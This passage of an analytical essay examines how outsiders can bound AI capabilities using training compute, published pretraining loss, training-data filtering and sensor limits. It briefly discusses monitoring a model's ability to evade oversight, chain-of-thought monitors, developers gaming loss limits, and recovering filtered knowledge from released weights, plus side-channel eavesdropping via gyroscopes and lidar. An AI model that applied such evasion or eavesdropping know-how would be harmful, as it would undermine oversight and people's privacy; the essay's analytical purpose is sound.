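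A g that is too low makes the bound too strict, so someone who wants to rule out a capability should use a value near the top of the range. The estimates also rest mostly on models released before 2026, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that g may have risen since.

A single g can't be right for every task. If g is 10, the compute boundary should shift by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8, every three months. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear shift in mathematics but little on four other benchmarks. An analyst can account for these differences by fitting a separate boundary for each task and replacing it when new models exceed it too often. That requires compute figures for the new models, which closed developers rarely publish.

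Model size matters too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some of the most important improvements help more at larger scales. One of its experiments, described in Epoch AI's essay, compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an equally good LSTM, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times less. If that pattern continues, a g measured on large models will be too high for small ones. The paper's experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so its conclusions about current models depend on a very long extrapolation.

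Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the bound. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. A small model's published compute normally leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. An outsider bounding small models should therefore choose a g that includes gains from distillation, since any developer with access to a stronger model can use them.

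Distillation helps the strongest models much less, because they have no stronger model to learn from. The ageing formula also lacks data for these models. If g is 10, a model trained today with 10²⁶ FLOP corresponds to the 10²⁷ FLOP point on a year-old curve. If nobody had trained a model with that much compute when the curve was made, the curve's value there is only an extrapolation.

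## Does published pretraining loss give a tighter bound?

A bound based on training compute goes out of date as developers learn to train better models with the same compute. Pretraining loss reflects those improvements, so it should be a better guide to a pretrained model's capabilities than compute is. However, it leaves out everything the developer does after pretraining, which is a lot for current models.

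Until late 2026, outsiders could rarely use loss to bound the capabilities of the leading closed models, because developers didn't publish it. OpenAI published a loss curve on 22 November, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Loss measures how a pretrained model performs, so strictly speaking it isn't a specification like a parameter count. But the public almost never uses the pretrained model itself, so for someone assessing the finished system, loss describes something the system was built from.

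### What log-perplexity measures

Developers often report loss as log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. At each point in a test text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The analyst takes the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token and drops the minus sign. Log-perplexity is the average of these values over the whole text.

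Suppose a test text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Then:

log-perplexity = (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 1.03

The perplexity is e^1.03, or about 2.8, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

The same probabilities determine how much a program could compress the text using the model. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. The three tokens above would take about 4.5 bits in total.

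On OpenAI's test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model reached about 0.76. Small differences add up over a long text. With a gap of 0.15, the later model assigns the true text about e^15 (3 million) times the probability that GPT-4 does over 100 tokens.

### The case for loss

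In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly put that intelligence to use. Pachocki therefore wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects gains in pretraining efficiency. Suppose two developers each spend 10²⁵ FLOP, but one has cleaner data and a better architecture. That developer's model will have a lower loss. An analyst who knows only the compute has to guess how much efficiency has improved since the bound was made, and Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year leaves a lot of room for error. A loss figure removes the need to guess the part of that improvement that comes from pretraining. This matters in practice because Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says that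 people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

Pachocki adds that the measure works no matter how much of the development process AI has taken over. If AI systems find better training methods faster than people did, the improvement will lower the loss but won't show up in a compute figure.

Pachocki wants developers to publish figures and also to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is developing a successor to current monitors, which read a model's chain of thought.

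### The faster fall since February 2026

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. The company measured them all on one fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

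The exact ratio is doubtful. METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A straight line also fits the earlier years poorly. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2's loss, almost three years later, was little different from GPT-4's, although the larger GPT-4.5 had a lower loss in between.

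Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for the change.

Ord has also objected to using code as the test. If newer models train on more code, their loss on code could fall quickly while their predictions of other text improve much less. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked for this by measuring open-weight models' loss on code, web text and a mixture of other data. The three measures were strongly correlated, and the choice between them hardly affected the study's main result. That is reassuring, but Ivanov didn't test OpenAI's models or use OpenAI's code.

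Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues that the figures fit what people already knew about OpenAI. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of improvements in a few months while also increasing its compute. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks METR should have discussed it as the default explanation.

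Anthropic's curve partly supports gw's account. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

To bound next year's models, an outsider needs to know whether the faster rate will continue. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at 0.156 a year, but nearly three years at 0.022 a year.

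### Models with equal loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 study of scaling laws, replied to Pachocki on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a model's pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

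Kaplan compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal index of general ability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

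GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in ability. OpenAI probably built all three on the same pretrained model or on very similar ones. If so, almost all the difference in ability comes from post-training and the long reasoning it makes possible. An analyst who took GPT-4o's score as the limit for models with a loss of 0.904 would have been wrong by more than 15 points when o1 came out.

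GPT-4.5 shows that pretraining still matters. It had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, although it lacked o1's training in long reasoning. But o3 scored another 12 points higher, despite having a higher loss than GPT-4.5. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) points out that a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Kaplan chose these comparisons to make an argument, and they come from the period when developers were first using reinforcement learning on a large scale, but the trends over time show the same mismatch. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's own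 index showed a matching change.

Techkoll describes a possible explanation from three METR researchers. A model's ability may depend both on its loss and on how well it uses additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. OpenAI's models may have improved mostly in their use of additional tokens before 2026 and more in loss since then. Loss doesn't measure how well a model uses additional tokens, because it measures only how well the model predicts someone else's text. METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

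Ivanov estimated the typical size of the effect from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The study fitted this formula:

ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Here a, b and c are constants, and c is how many points ability rises each year among models with the same loss. The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over roughly the same period, the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so ability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

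A bound based on loss therefore goes out of date too. If this rate holds, an analyst should raise a year-old bound by about 7 ECI points, or 9 to be cautious. The result may not apply to closed models, as Ivanov acknowledges, especially if a limit on loss led companies to put all their effort into post-training. Ivanov also didn't repeat the calculation with training compute instead of loss, so the study doesn't show which gives the tighter bound on a finished model.

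### Tokenizers and test sets

An outsider can't directly compare OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's, partly because the companies use different tokenizers. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, so that each has a total loss of 900 on it. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,200, the first model has a loss of 0.90 per token and the second has 0.75, although they predict the passage equally well.

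*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so on a simple comparison its models would seem much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment isn't hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem. Ivanov made a correction of this kind. But an outsider needs the character and token counts to do so.

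The test set is harder to deal with because some text is much easier to predict than other text. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that each company uses its own data and units. Kaplan therefore compares only the shapes of the two curves. Even their slopes are only roughly comparable, because a company that splits text into 20% more tokens will report a yearly fall in loss about 17% smaller for the same improvement.

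A shared test set would solve this, but developers might train on it if it were public. A model that had memorised the test would have a very low loss without being any better at predicting new text. An independent body could instead collect recent text, keep it private and test each company's pretrained models on it. Ivanov tested models on text from after all their training data ended, which was possible because anyone can download the models' weights. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give the independent body access to their models.

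### How a developer could game the measure

A company that wants to stay within a limit on loss has a reason to make its loss look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter because it gives some of the true tokens a probability of zero.

A less obvious version would be enough to evade a limit. If the developer of a model with a loss of 0.70 makes it give a probability of one in a billion to one token in every hundred, each of those tokens adds about 20.7 to the total loss. The average then rises by about 0.2 to about 0.9, which is close to GPT-4's loss. The model still predicts the other 99 tokens as well as before.

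Kaplan also argues that companies could avoid a limit at almost no cost. According to oaoage, they could change the training setup or the test format. A company might also move some of its training data from pretraining to a later stage, since the border between the stages is a convention. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that a company could easily sabotage its results on a particular dataset.

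OpenAI had no limit to evade when it published its figures, so there is little reason to suspect this kind of manipulation in them. If developers adopted a limit, outsiders would need to know the test procedure before using a high loss to rule out any capability.

A limit could also weaken the link between loss and ability even if no company cheats. Kaplan expects it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. All three require measuring the finished model or its effects, so outsiders without access can't use them in place of a specification.

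### General ability and particular abilities

A lower loss is good evidence that a model will be more capable in general, at least when the developer and post-training methods stay similar. In Ivanov's data, loss and release date together explained 90% of the variance in ECI scores. Anthropic's curve also includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss, and its ability score is well above that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

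Forecasting a particular ability is much harder. A model's loss is an average over many tokens, most of which may be unrelated to that ability. Better predictions of variable names and punctuation can lower the loss as much as better predictions of the few tokens a proof depends on.

A lower loss doesn't even guarantee more correct answers on the test text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity, which rises and falls with loss, doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because it also rewards confidence. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.67. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.4 once, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.10.

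Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, but this links the ability to a loss figure only after the ability appeared. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Research on open models gives little reason to expect better forecasts soon, since Lourie and colleagues found that scores on most of the tasks they checked did not follow a simple trend with loss.

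If an outsider learned that an unreleased OpenAI model had a loss of 0.69, measured in the same way as the losses of the company's earlier models, they could reasonably expect it to be stronger overall than those models. They couldn't tell from the loss whether the model could find a flaw in a particular encryption scheme. They couldn't rule that out from the record of earlier models either, because none of those whose results OpenAI had published would have had a loss that low.

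## What do gaps in the training data rule out?

A model's pretraining loss is a poor guide to which particular tasks it can do. For some subjects, the contents of its training data are more useful. A model that has never read about a subject will probably fail at it, unless it can work out the missing material from what it has read.

### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They separate form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. Those intentions usually concern something outside language, such as a window that someone wants open. They conclude that a system trained only on the expressions has no way to learn the intentions behind them.

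Their best-known illustration is a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

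The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it repeats something B used to say in similar exchanges, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this reply, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

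Bender and Koller don't think more messages would help. They argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep saying new things about a changing world.

### Meaning and performance

Some critics reject this account of meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, and that pointing to an object is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. For example, "justice" and "unless" have meanings, but there is no object to point to for either word. A model could learn many such roles from text.

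Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick also published an experiment on this question in 2022. They drew small grids in text characters, showed models a few examples of positions labelled "left", and tested whether the models could then use "right" in a new grid. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, often could, while smaller ones did poorly. It also did well when the researchers rotated all the directions together, so that relying on memorised text would have produced wrong answers. It did much worse when they assigned the labels at random, which suggests that it was relying on how the words relate to one another.

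Bender and Koller could reply that the labelled examples supplied the link to the world that text lacks, and they accept that extra data of this kind can teach meaning. But a few examples were enough, and any user can put that many in a prompt, so the gap does little to limit what a system can do.

An outsider who wants an upper bound needs a task that the model will fail, and doesn't have to decide whether the model understands anything. Bender and Koller offered some such tasks. In one, they had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. They called the problem "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

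That prediction failed almost at once. In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind. With some worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model can't have memorised most of the answers.

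The octopus argument's weak point as a bound on performance is its assumption that the octopus must memorise. A model that learns to add column by column doesn't need to have seen each sum, and other skills may generalise similarly.

The argument also applies to fewer and fewer real systems. Many current models learn from images as well as text, and from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Even ordinary text contains more than form in Bender and Koller's sense. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub and say that it could not learn to execute a program. But they concede that such code includes unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, and that a suitably equipped learner could use them.

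### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun made a more specific prediction in a 2022 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed this was so obvious that no text in the world explained it. He concluded that even a very powerful text-trained model, a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

A year later, GPT-4 answered questions like this with ease, according to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. OpenAI built GPT-4 to accept images as well as text, so it isn't a clean test of what a model can learn from text alone.

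GPT-3 is a better test, because it learned only from text. *Causal Parrots* (2023) reports that when asked about a ball placed on a tilted board above a bucket, GPT-3 answered that the ball ends up in the bucket. In *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023), a user asked ChatGPT what happens if they push a vase 51 cm from the middle of a round table one metre across. ChatGPT replied that the vase would fall off, since the edge is only 50 cm from the middle. It added that a glass vase would probably shatter on a paved floor, while a metal one might only get a dent.

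*Causal Parrots* holds that language models recite causal facts from their training text instead of reasoning about causes. Which of the two they do doesn't matter for a bound, because LeCun's argument fails in both cases. Either the models reasoned and didn't need a text that explained the answer, or they recited a text that existed after all.

A famous example can also leak into later training data. The transcript of LeCun's interview, for instance, now explains in text what happens to the object on the table. That can't account for much of GPT-4's success, since most of its pretraining data came from before September 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* guarded against a similar problem when it tested a later version of GPT-3 on common-sense questions that GPT-2 had failed. It followed each original question with a similar one, in case OpenAI had added the original by hand. The later model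 did much better on both sets.

Text probably contains many indirect descriptions of the table. People write about coffee that spills when someone bumps a desk and plates that slide around on a ship, so the general rule doesn't have to appear in any single sentence.

Answering a question about objects is easier than handling them. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) put language models in control of an agent in a simulated 3D world, and they did worse than human children at tasks such as tracking hidden objects. That was two years ago, so the result is weak evidence about current models. LeCun still holds the broader view, saying in Gamble's *AI for the Real World* that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday tasks that need common sense and planning. The table example shows how easily an expert can misjudge what text leaves out, but it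 doesn't settle whether he is right.

### Working out what the data leave out

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine clues from separate documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on short documents that each contained one clue. In one experiment, each document gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed city identified only by a code number. Afterwards, a model could say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer questions about it, although the prompt contained none of the clues and the model didn't write out any reasoning.

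No single document contained the answer, but the documents together determined it. One distance places the city on a circle around a known city. A second distance narrows the location to at most two points, and a third usually identifies the right one.

The researchers got similar results with other hidden facts. Models trained on individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could write a definition of f and compute its inverse.

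The models were unreliable, though, especially when they were smaller or the hidden structure was complicated. The clues were also easier to combine than they would be in practice, because the extra training consisted of little else. After a developer removes a topic from trillions of tokens, the remaining clues may be rare and far apart. On the other hand, these models had to answer immediately, while a current model can reason at length about what it remembers.

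A model can also fill a gap with related skills. Someone who can read code closely enough to find ordinary bugs already has most of the skills needed to find security flaws, and the same may be true of a model, even if its training data contain nothing about hacking.

The simplest way to fill a gap is to supply the missing material when the model runs. A model that was not trained on a company's holiday policy can answer questions about it once an employee pastes the policy into the prompt.

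### An experiment with filtered biology data

The best way to find out what a gap excludes is to create one on purpose and compare the resulting model with one trained on the full data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology related to biological weapons. It measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge that is close to dangerous topics but harmless in itself.

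The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To build a filter, they had another language model extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on the target topics. Their strong filter deleted any training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

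The models therefore had the same architecture, parameter count and training compute, and no bound based on those figures could distinguish them. Their knowledge differed considerably:

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, choosing among four visible answers | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| WMDP-Bio, judging each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | Varies |

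In the second row, the model never receives the four answers together. The researchers calculate the probability it assigns to each one and count the most probable as its choice. On this version, the filter reduced the model's score to the level of random guessing.

On the ordinary multiple-choice version, the filtered model still beat chance by about ten points. Some of that margin may come from test-taking tricks, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but they may not have caught every giveaway.

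The half-point fall on general tests is probably not meaningful, because the averages for differently filtered models ranged from 55.5% to 57.9%. Even a more selective version of the filtering, which used a second model to check the documents that the word list had flagged, added less than 1% to the training compute.

These models were small and weak. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model got about half of the standard WMDP-Bio questions right. The experiment can't rule out that a much larger model could learn more from the few relevant passages a filter misses, or infer more from the rest of the data.

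The gap also disappeared when the models could read the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. With the right abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. A data gap therefore rules out little for a system with a search tool, at least for facts easy to find online. O'Brien and colleagues note that a user could look up such facts without the model, so the model may not add much danger.

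Filtering seems to work less well on tendencies than on facts. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate into harmful replies than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request.

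People who have a model's weights can sometimes restore what a filter removed. The filtered models withstood such attempts more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining, but none of the models withstood the strongest combination of methods the researchers tried. The researchers also point out that other attackers might recover more than they did.

### Missing viruses in a DNA model

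Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, has a similar gap. It learned to predict DNA sequences from roughly 9 trillion letters of genetic code, much as a language model learns to predict text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi.

Because of this omission, Evo 2 predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly and was nearly useless at judging how mutations would affect their proteins, although it did well on much of the rest of biology. A virus's genome results from a long and partly accidental history, so a model can't reconstruct it from the genomes of bacteria and mammals. But Evo 2's weights are public, and other researchers later restored some of the missing ability.

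### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering had a much smaller effect on hacking skill. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the company wanted to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws while keeping its general programming skill.

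K3.1 Pro scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of that ability, compared with 90.5% for a version without the removal. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore reduced the gain over Kimi K3 from 57.5 points to 48, which left about five sixths of it.

Removing the hacking data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which might matter to an attacker who needs many steps in a row to succeed. But an outsider who knew only that Moonshot had removed the data would have been badly wrong to conclude that the new model must be no better at hacking than the old one.

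The most likely explanation is that exploiting software depends mostly on skills that Moonshot wanted to keep, such as reading unfamiliar code, testing ideas and persisting through a long task. Moonshot may also have filtered too late to remove much. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says the model was built on the same base as K3 and differs mostly because of post-training. If so, its parameters already contained whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

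The scores come from Moonshot itself, and Maier pointed out in late October that nobody outside the company could check them until it released the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November. The case also differs from *Deep Ignorance* in too many ways for a direct comparison. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained, and their filter covered all of training.

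### Which gaps exclude the most

A gap excludes most when the missing fact is arbitrary. Suppose that a fact is one of K equally likely possibilities, and that nothing the model has read or can look up bears on it. Then no model, however large, can name it with a probability above:

1 / K

For a random ten-digit phone number, that is one in ten billion. Clues can raise this, but if the clues have M possible versions, the chance is at most M / K. For example, a document that gives the number's last three digits has 1,000 possible versions, so the chance is at most one in ten million.

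Unlike most bounds from training data, this one is mathematical. It covers passwords, the contents of a sealed envelope, and a lottery draw held after the training data end. Outsiders can apply it fairly often, because some developers publish their training cutoff dates. But it no longer holds once the system can search the web or try many guesses and see which one works.

Obscure facts about the real world, such as a virus's genome or the year a small museum opened, come next. They aren't random, but other knowledge narrows them down only slightly. Practical procedures are harder to judge. A model might derive most steps of a laboratory method from general chemistry and still fail because it lacks one detail that people found by trial and error. If it can run experiments, or work with someone who can, it may find that detail the same way.

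General skills such as arithmetic, everyday physics and programming are at the other end of the range, because a model can learn each from a vast number of examples across many parts of its data. Removing every text about one use of such a skill leaves most of the skill in place. The absence of textbooks on reasoning or hacking is therefore poor evidence for an upper bound on a model's ability in either.

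### What an outsider would need to know about a filter

A developer's statement that it filtered its data is not enough for a bound. An outsider would also need to know:

- What the filter targeted, and in which languages and formats. A list of English terms may miss a French article or a photographed page.
- Which stages of training it covered. A developer may filter pretraining data thoroughly and then train the model on the outputs of an unfiltered one, which could bring the topic back.
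- How much it missed.
- How the model compares with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. A low score alone might only mean that the model is weak.
- Whether the finished system can look things up, and whether other people can modify the weights.

The number of documents a filter misses matters more than the percentage, so the same filter can remove a rare fact completely and hardly affect a common one. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the documents that state a fact. If 50,000 documents state it, about 500 remain, and Allen-Zhu and Li's small models stored a good deal from facts that appeared only 100 times in their training data. If only 40 documents state it, and the filter's misses are independent, there is a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) that none remains.

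Outsiders rarely get this information. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Moonshot published scores with and without its filter, which is more useful than only stating that it used one. The public summaries that EU law requires describe training content too broadly to show whether a particular fact is missing.

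## What do a system's sensors rule out?

A system can sometimes make up for a gap in its training data by observing its surroundings, but only through the sensors it has. If no information about an event reaches those sensors or arrives by another route, no model, however capable, can work out what happened. People often misapply this limit because many sensors pick up much more than their names suggest.

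### The data-processing inequality

Information theory states the limit exactly. Let X be what someone wants to know, such as the words spoken in a room. Let Y be a sensor's readings, and let Z be whatever a program produces from those readings, such as a transcript. If the program has no other source of information about X, then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The formula, called the data-processing inequality, means that processing can lose information about X or make it easier to use, but can't add any. It applies to every program, including AI models that don't exist yet.

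Suppose one of ten people, all equally likely, has walked into a room, and a motion detector reports a single 0 or 1. That is at most one bit, and identifying one person out of ten takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Even the best program can name only one person for each of the two outputs, so it will be right at most 20% of the time. If the detector reports four times, there are 16 possible patterns, so the number of patterns no longer rules out identifying the person every time. Whether different people produce different patterns would have to be tested by experiment.

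### A worked sampling limit

Outsiders can rarely calculate the mutual information for a real sensor, so they use simpler limits. The best known is the sampling limit, which says that a sensor taking f readings per second can fully capture only vibrations below f/2 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). A telephone system takes 8,000 readings per second, so it captures sound below 4,000 Hz. In 2014, phones let apps read the gyroscope, which measures rotation, at most 200 times per second. That gives a limit of 100 Hz, below most of the sound in speech.

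Higher sounds can still leave a trace, however. At f readings per second, a tone of frequency F produces the same readings as a tone of frequency:

|F − N × f|, for any whole number N

In *Gyrophone*, Michalevsky, Boneh and Nakibly played a 280 Hz tone near a phone whose gyroscope took 200 samples per second. The gyroscope recorded a strong signal at 80 Hz. This effect, called aliasing, shifted the tone down by the sampling rate (280 − 200 = 80). These readings alone therefore can't distinguish a 280 Hz tone from an 80 Hz tone, but someone who already knows that one of them is impossible can still identify the other.

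### Sound without a microphone

A phone's gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass, which sound can shake. Michalevsky and colleagues played recordings of spoken digits through loudspeakers at about 75 decibels, the level of a loud conversation. Software trained on one speaker's voice recognised 65% of that speaker's words from the gyroscope of a Nexus 4 phone. For a mixed group of ten speakers, the figure was 17%. On a Samsung Galaxy S III, the same method recognised 7% of the mixed group's words, no better than guessing, possibly because that phone filters out higher frequencies. Both phones have a gyroscope, but their signals contain different information.

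Sound moves ordinary objects, typically by a thousandth of a millimetre or less. In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014) recovered sound from silent high-speed video of such objects. They detected movements as small as a thousandth of a pixel by averaging over many pixels. An analyst who assumed that a camera can't register movements smaller than a pixel would have ruled this out.

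In one test, the camera filmed a bag of chips through soundproof glass at 4,000 frames per second, and the recovered speech was noisy but understandable. In another, recorded sentences scored 0.59 to 0.77 for intelligibility on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as with a laser instrument for measuring vibrations. Most of the sounds were loud, at 80 decibels or more, and a brick gave almost no signal.

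Davis and colleagues also recovered sound with an ordinary camera running at 60 frames per second. Like most phone cameras, it records each frame one row at a time. The rows are 16 millionths of a second apart, so the camera takes about 62,000 readings per second, with gaps between frames. Its limit came from the exposure time of 1/2,000 of a second, which blurs any vibration much faster than 2,000 Hz. This limit is 67 times the 30 Hz obtained by applying the sampling rule to the frame rate.

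Many robot vacuum cleaners map rooms with lidar, which measures distances with a rotating laser. Sami, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Spying with Your Robot Vacuum Cleaner*, used a vacuum's lidar to pick up vibrations from household objects near a loudspeaker. In normal use, the laser returns to a given point only five times per second, which is far too slow to capture speech. If the laser stops turning, the 360 readings it would have spread over each rotation all come from a single point, at a rate of 1,800 per second.

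| Sensor | Task | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone gyroscope | Recognise one of 11 words from a known speaker | 65% | 9% |
| Phone gyroscope | Identify one of ten speakers | 50% | 10% |
| Vacuum lidar | Recognise one of ten digits from a known speaker | 91% | 10% |
| Vacuum lidar | Identify one of ten speakers | 67.5% | 10% |
| Vacuum lidar | Identify one of ten news programmes from 20 seconds of its theme music | Over 90% | 10% |

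The lidar results required an attacker to take control of the robot and stop the laser from turning. The researchers' prototype used extra hardware for this, although they say a real attack would not need it. In the speech tests, the laser pointed at a rubbish bin 20 cm from a speaker playing at 70 decibels. With other objects, accuracy on digits ranged from 48% to 92%.

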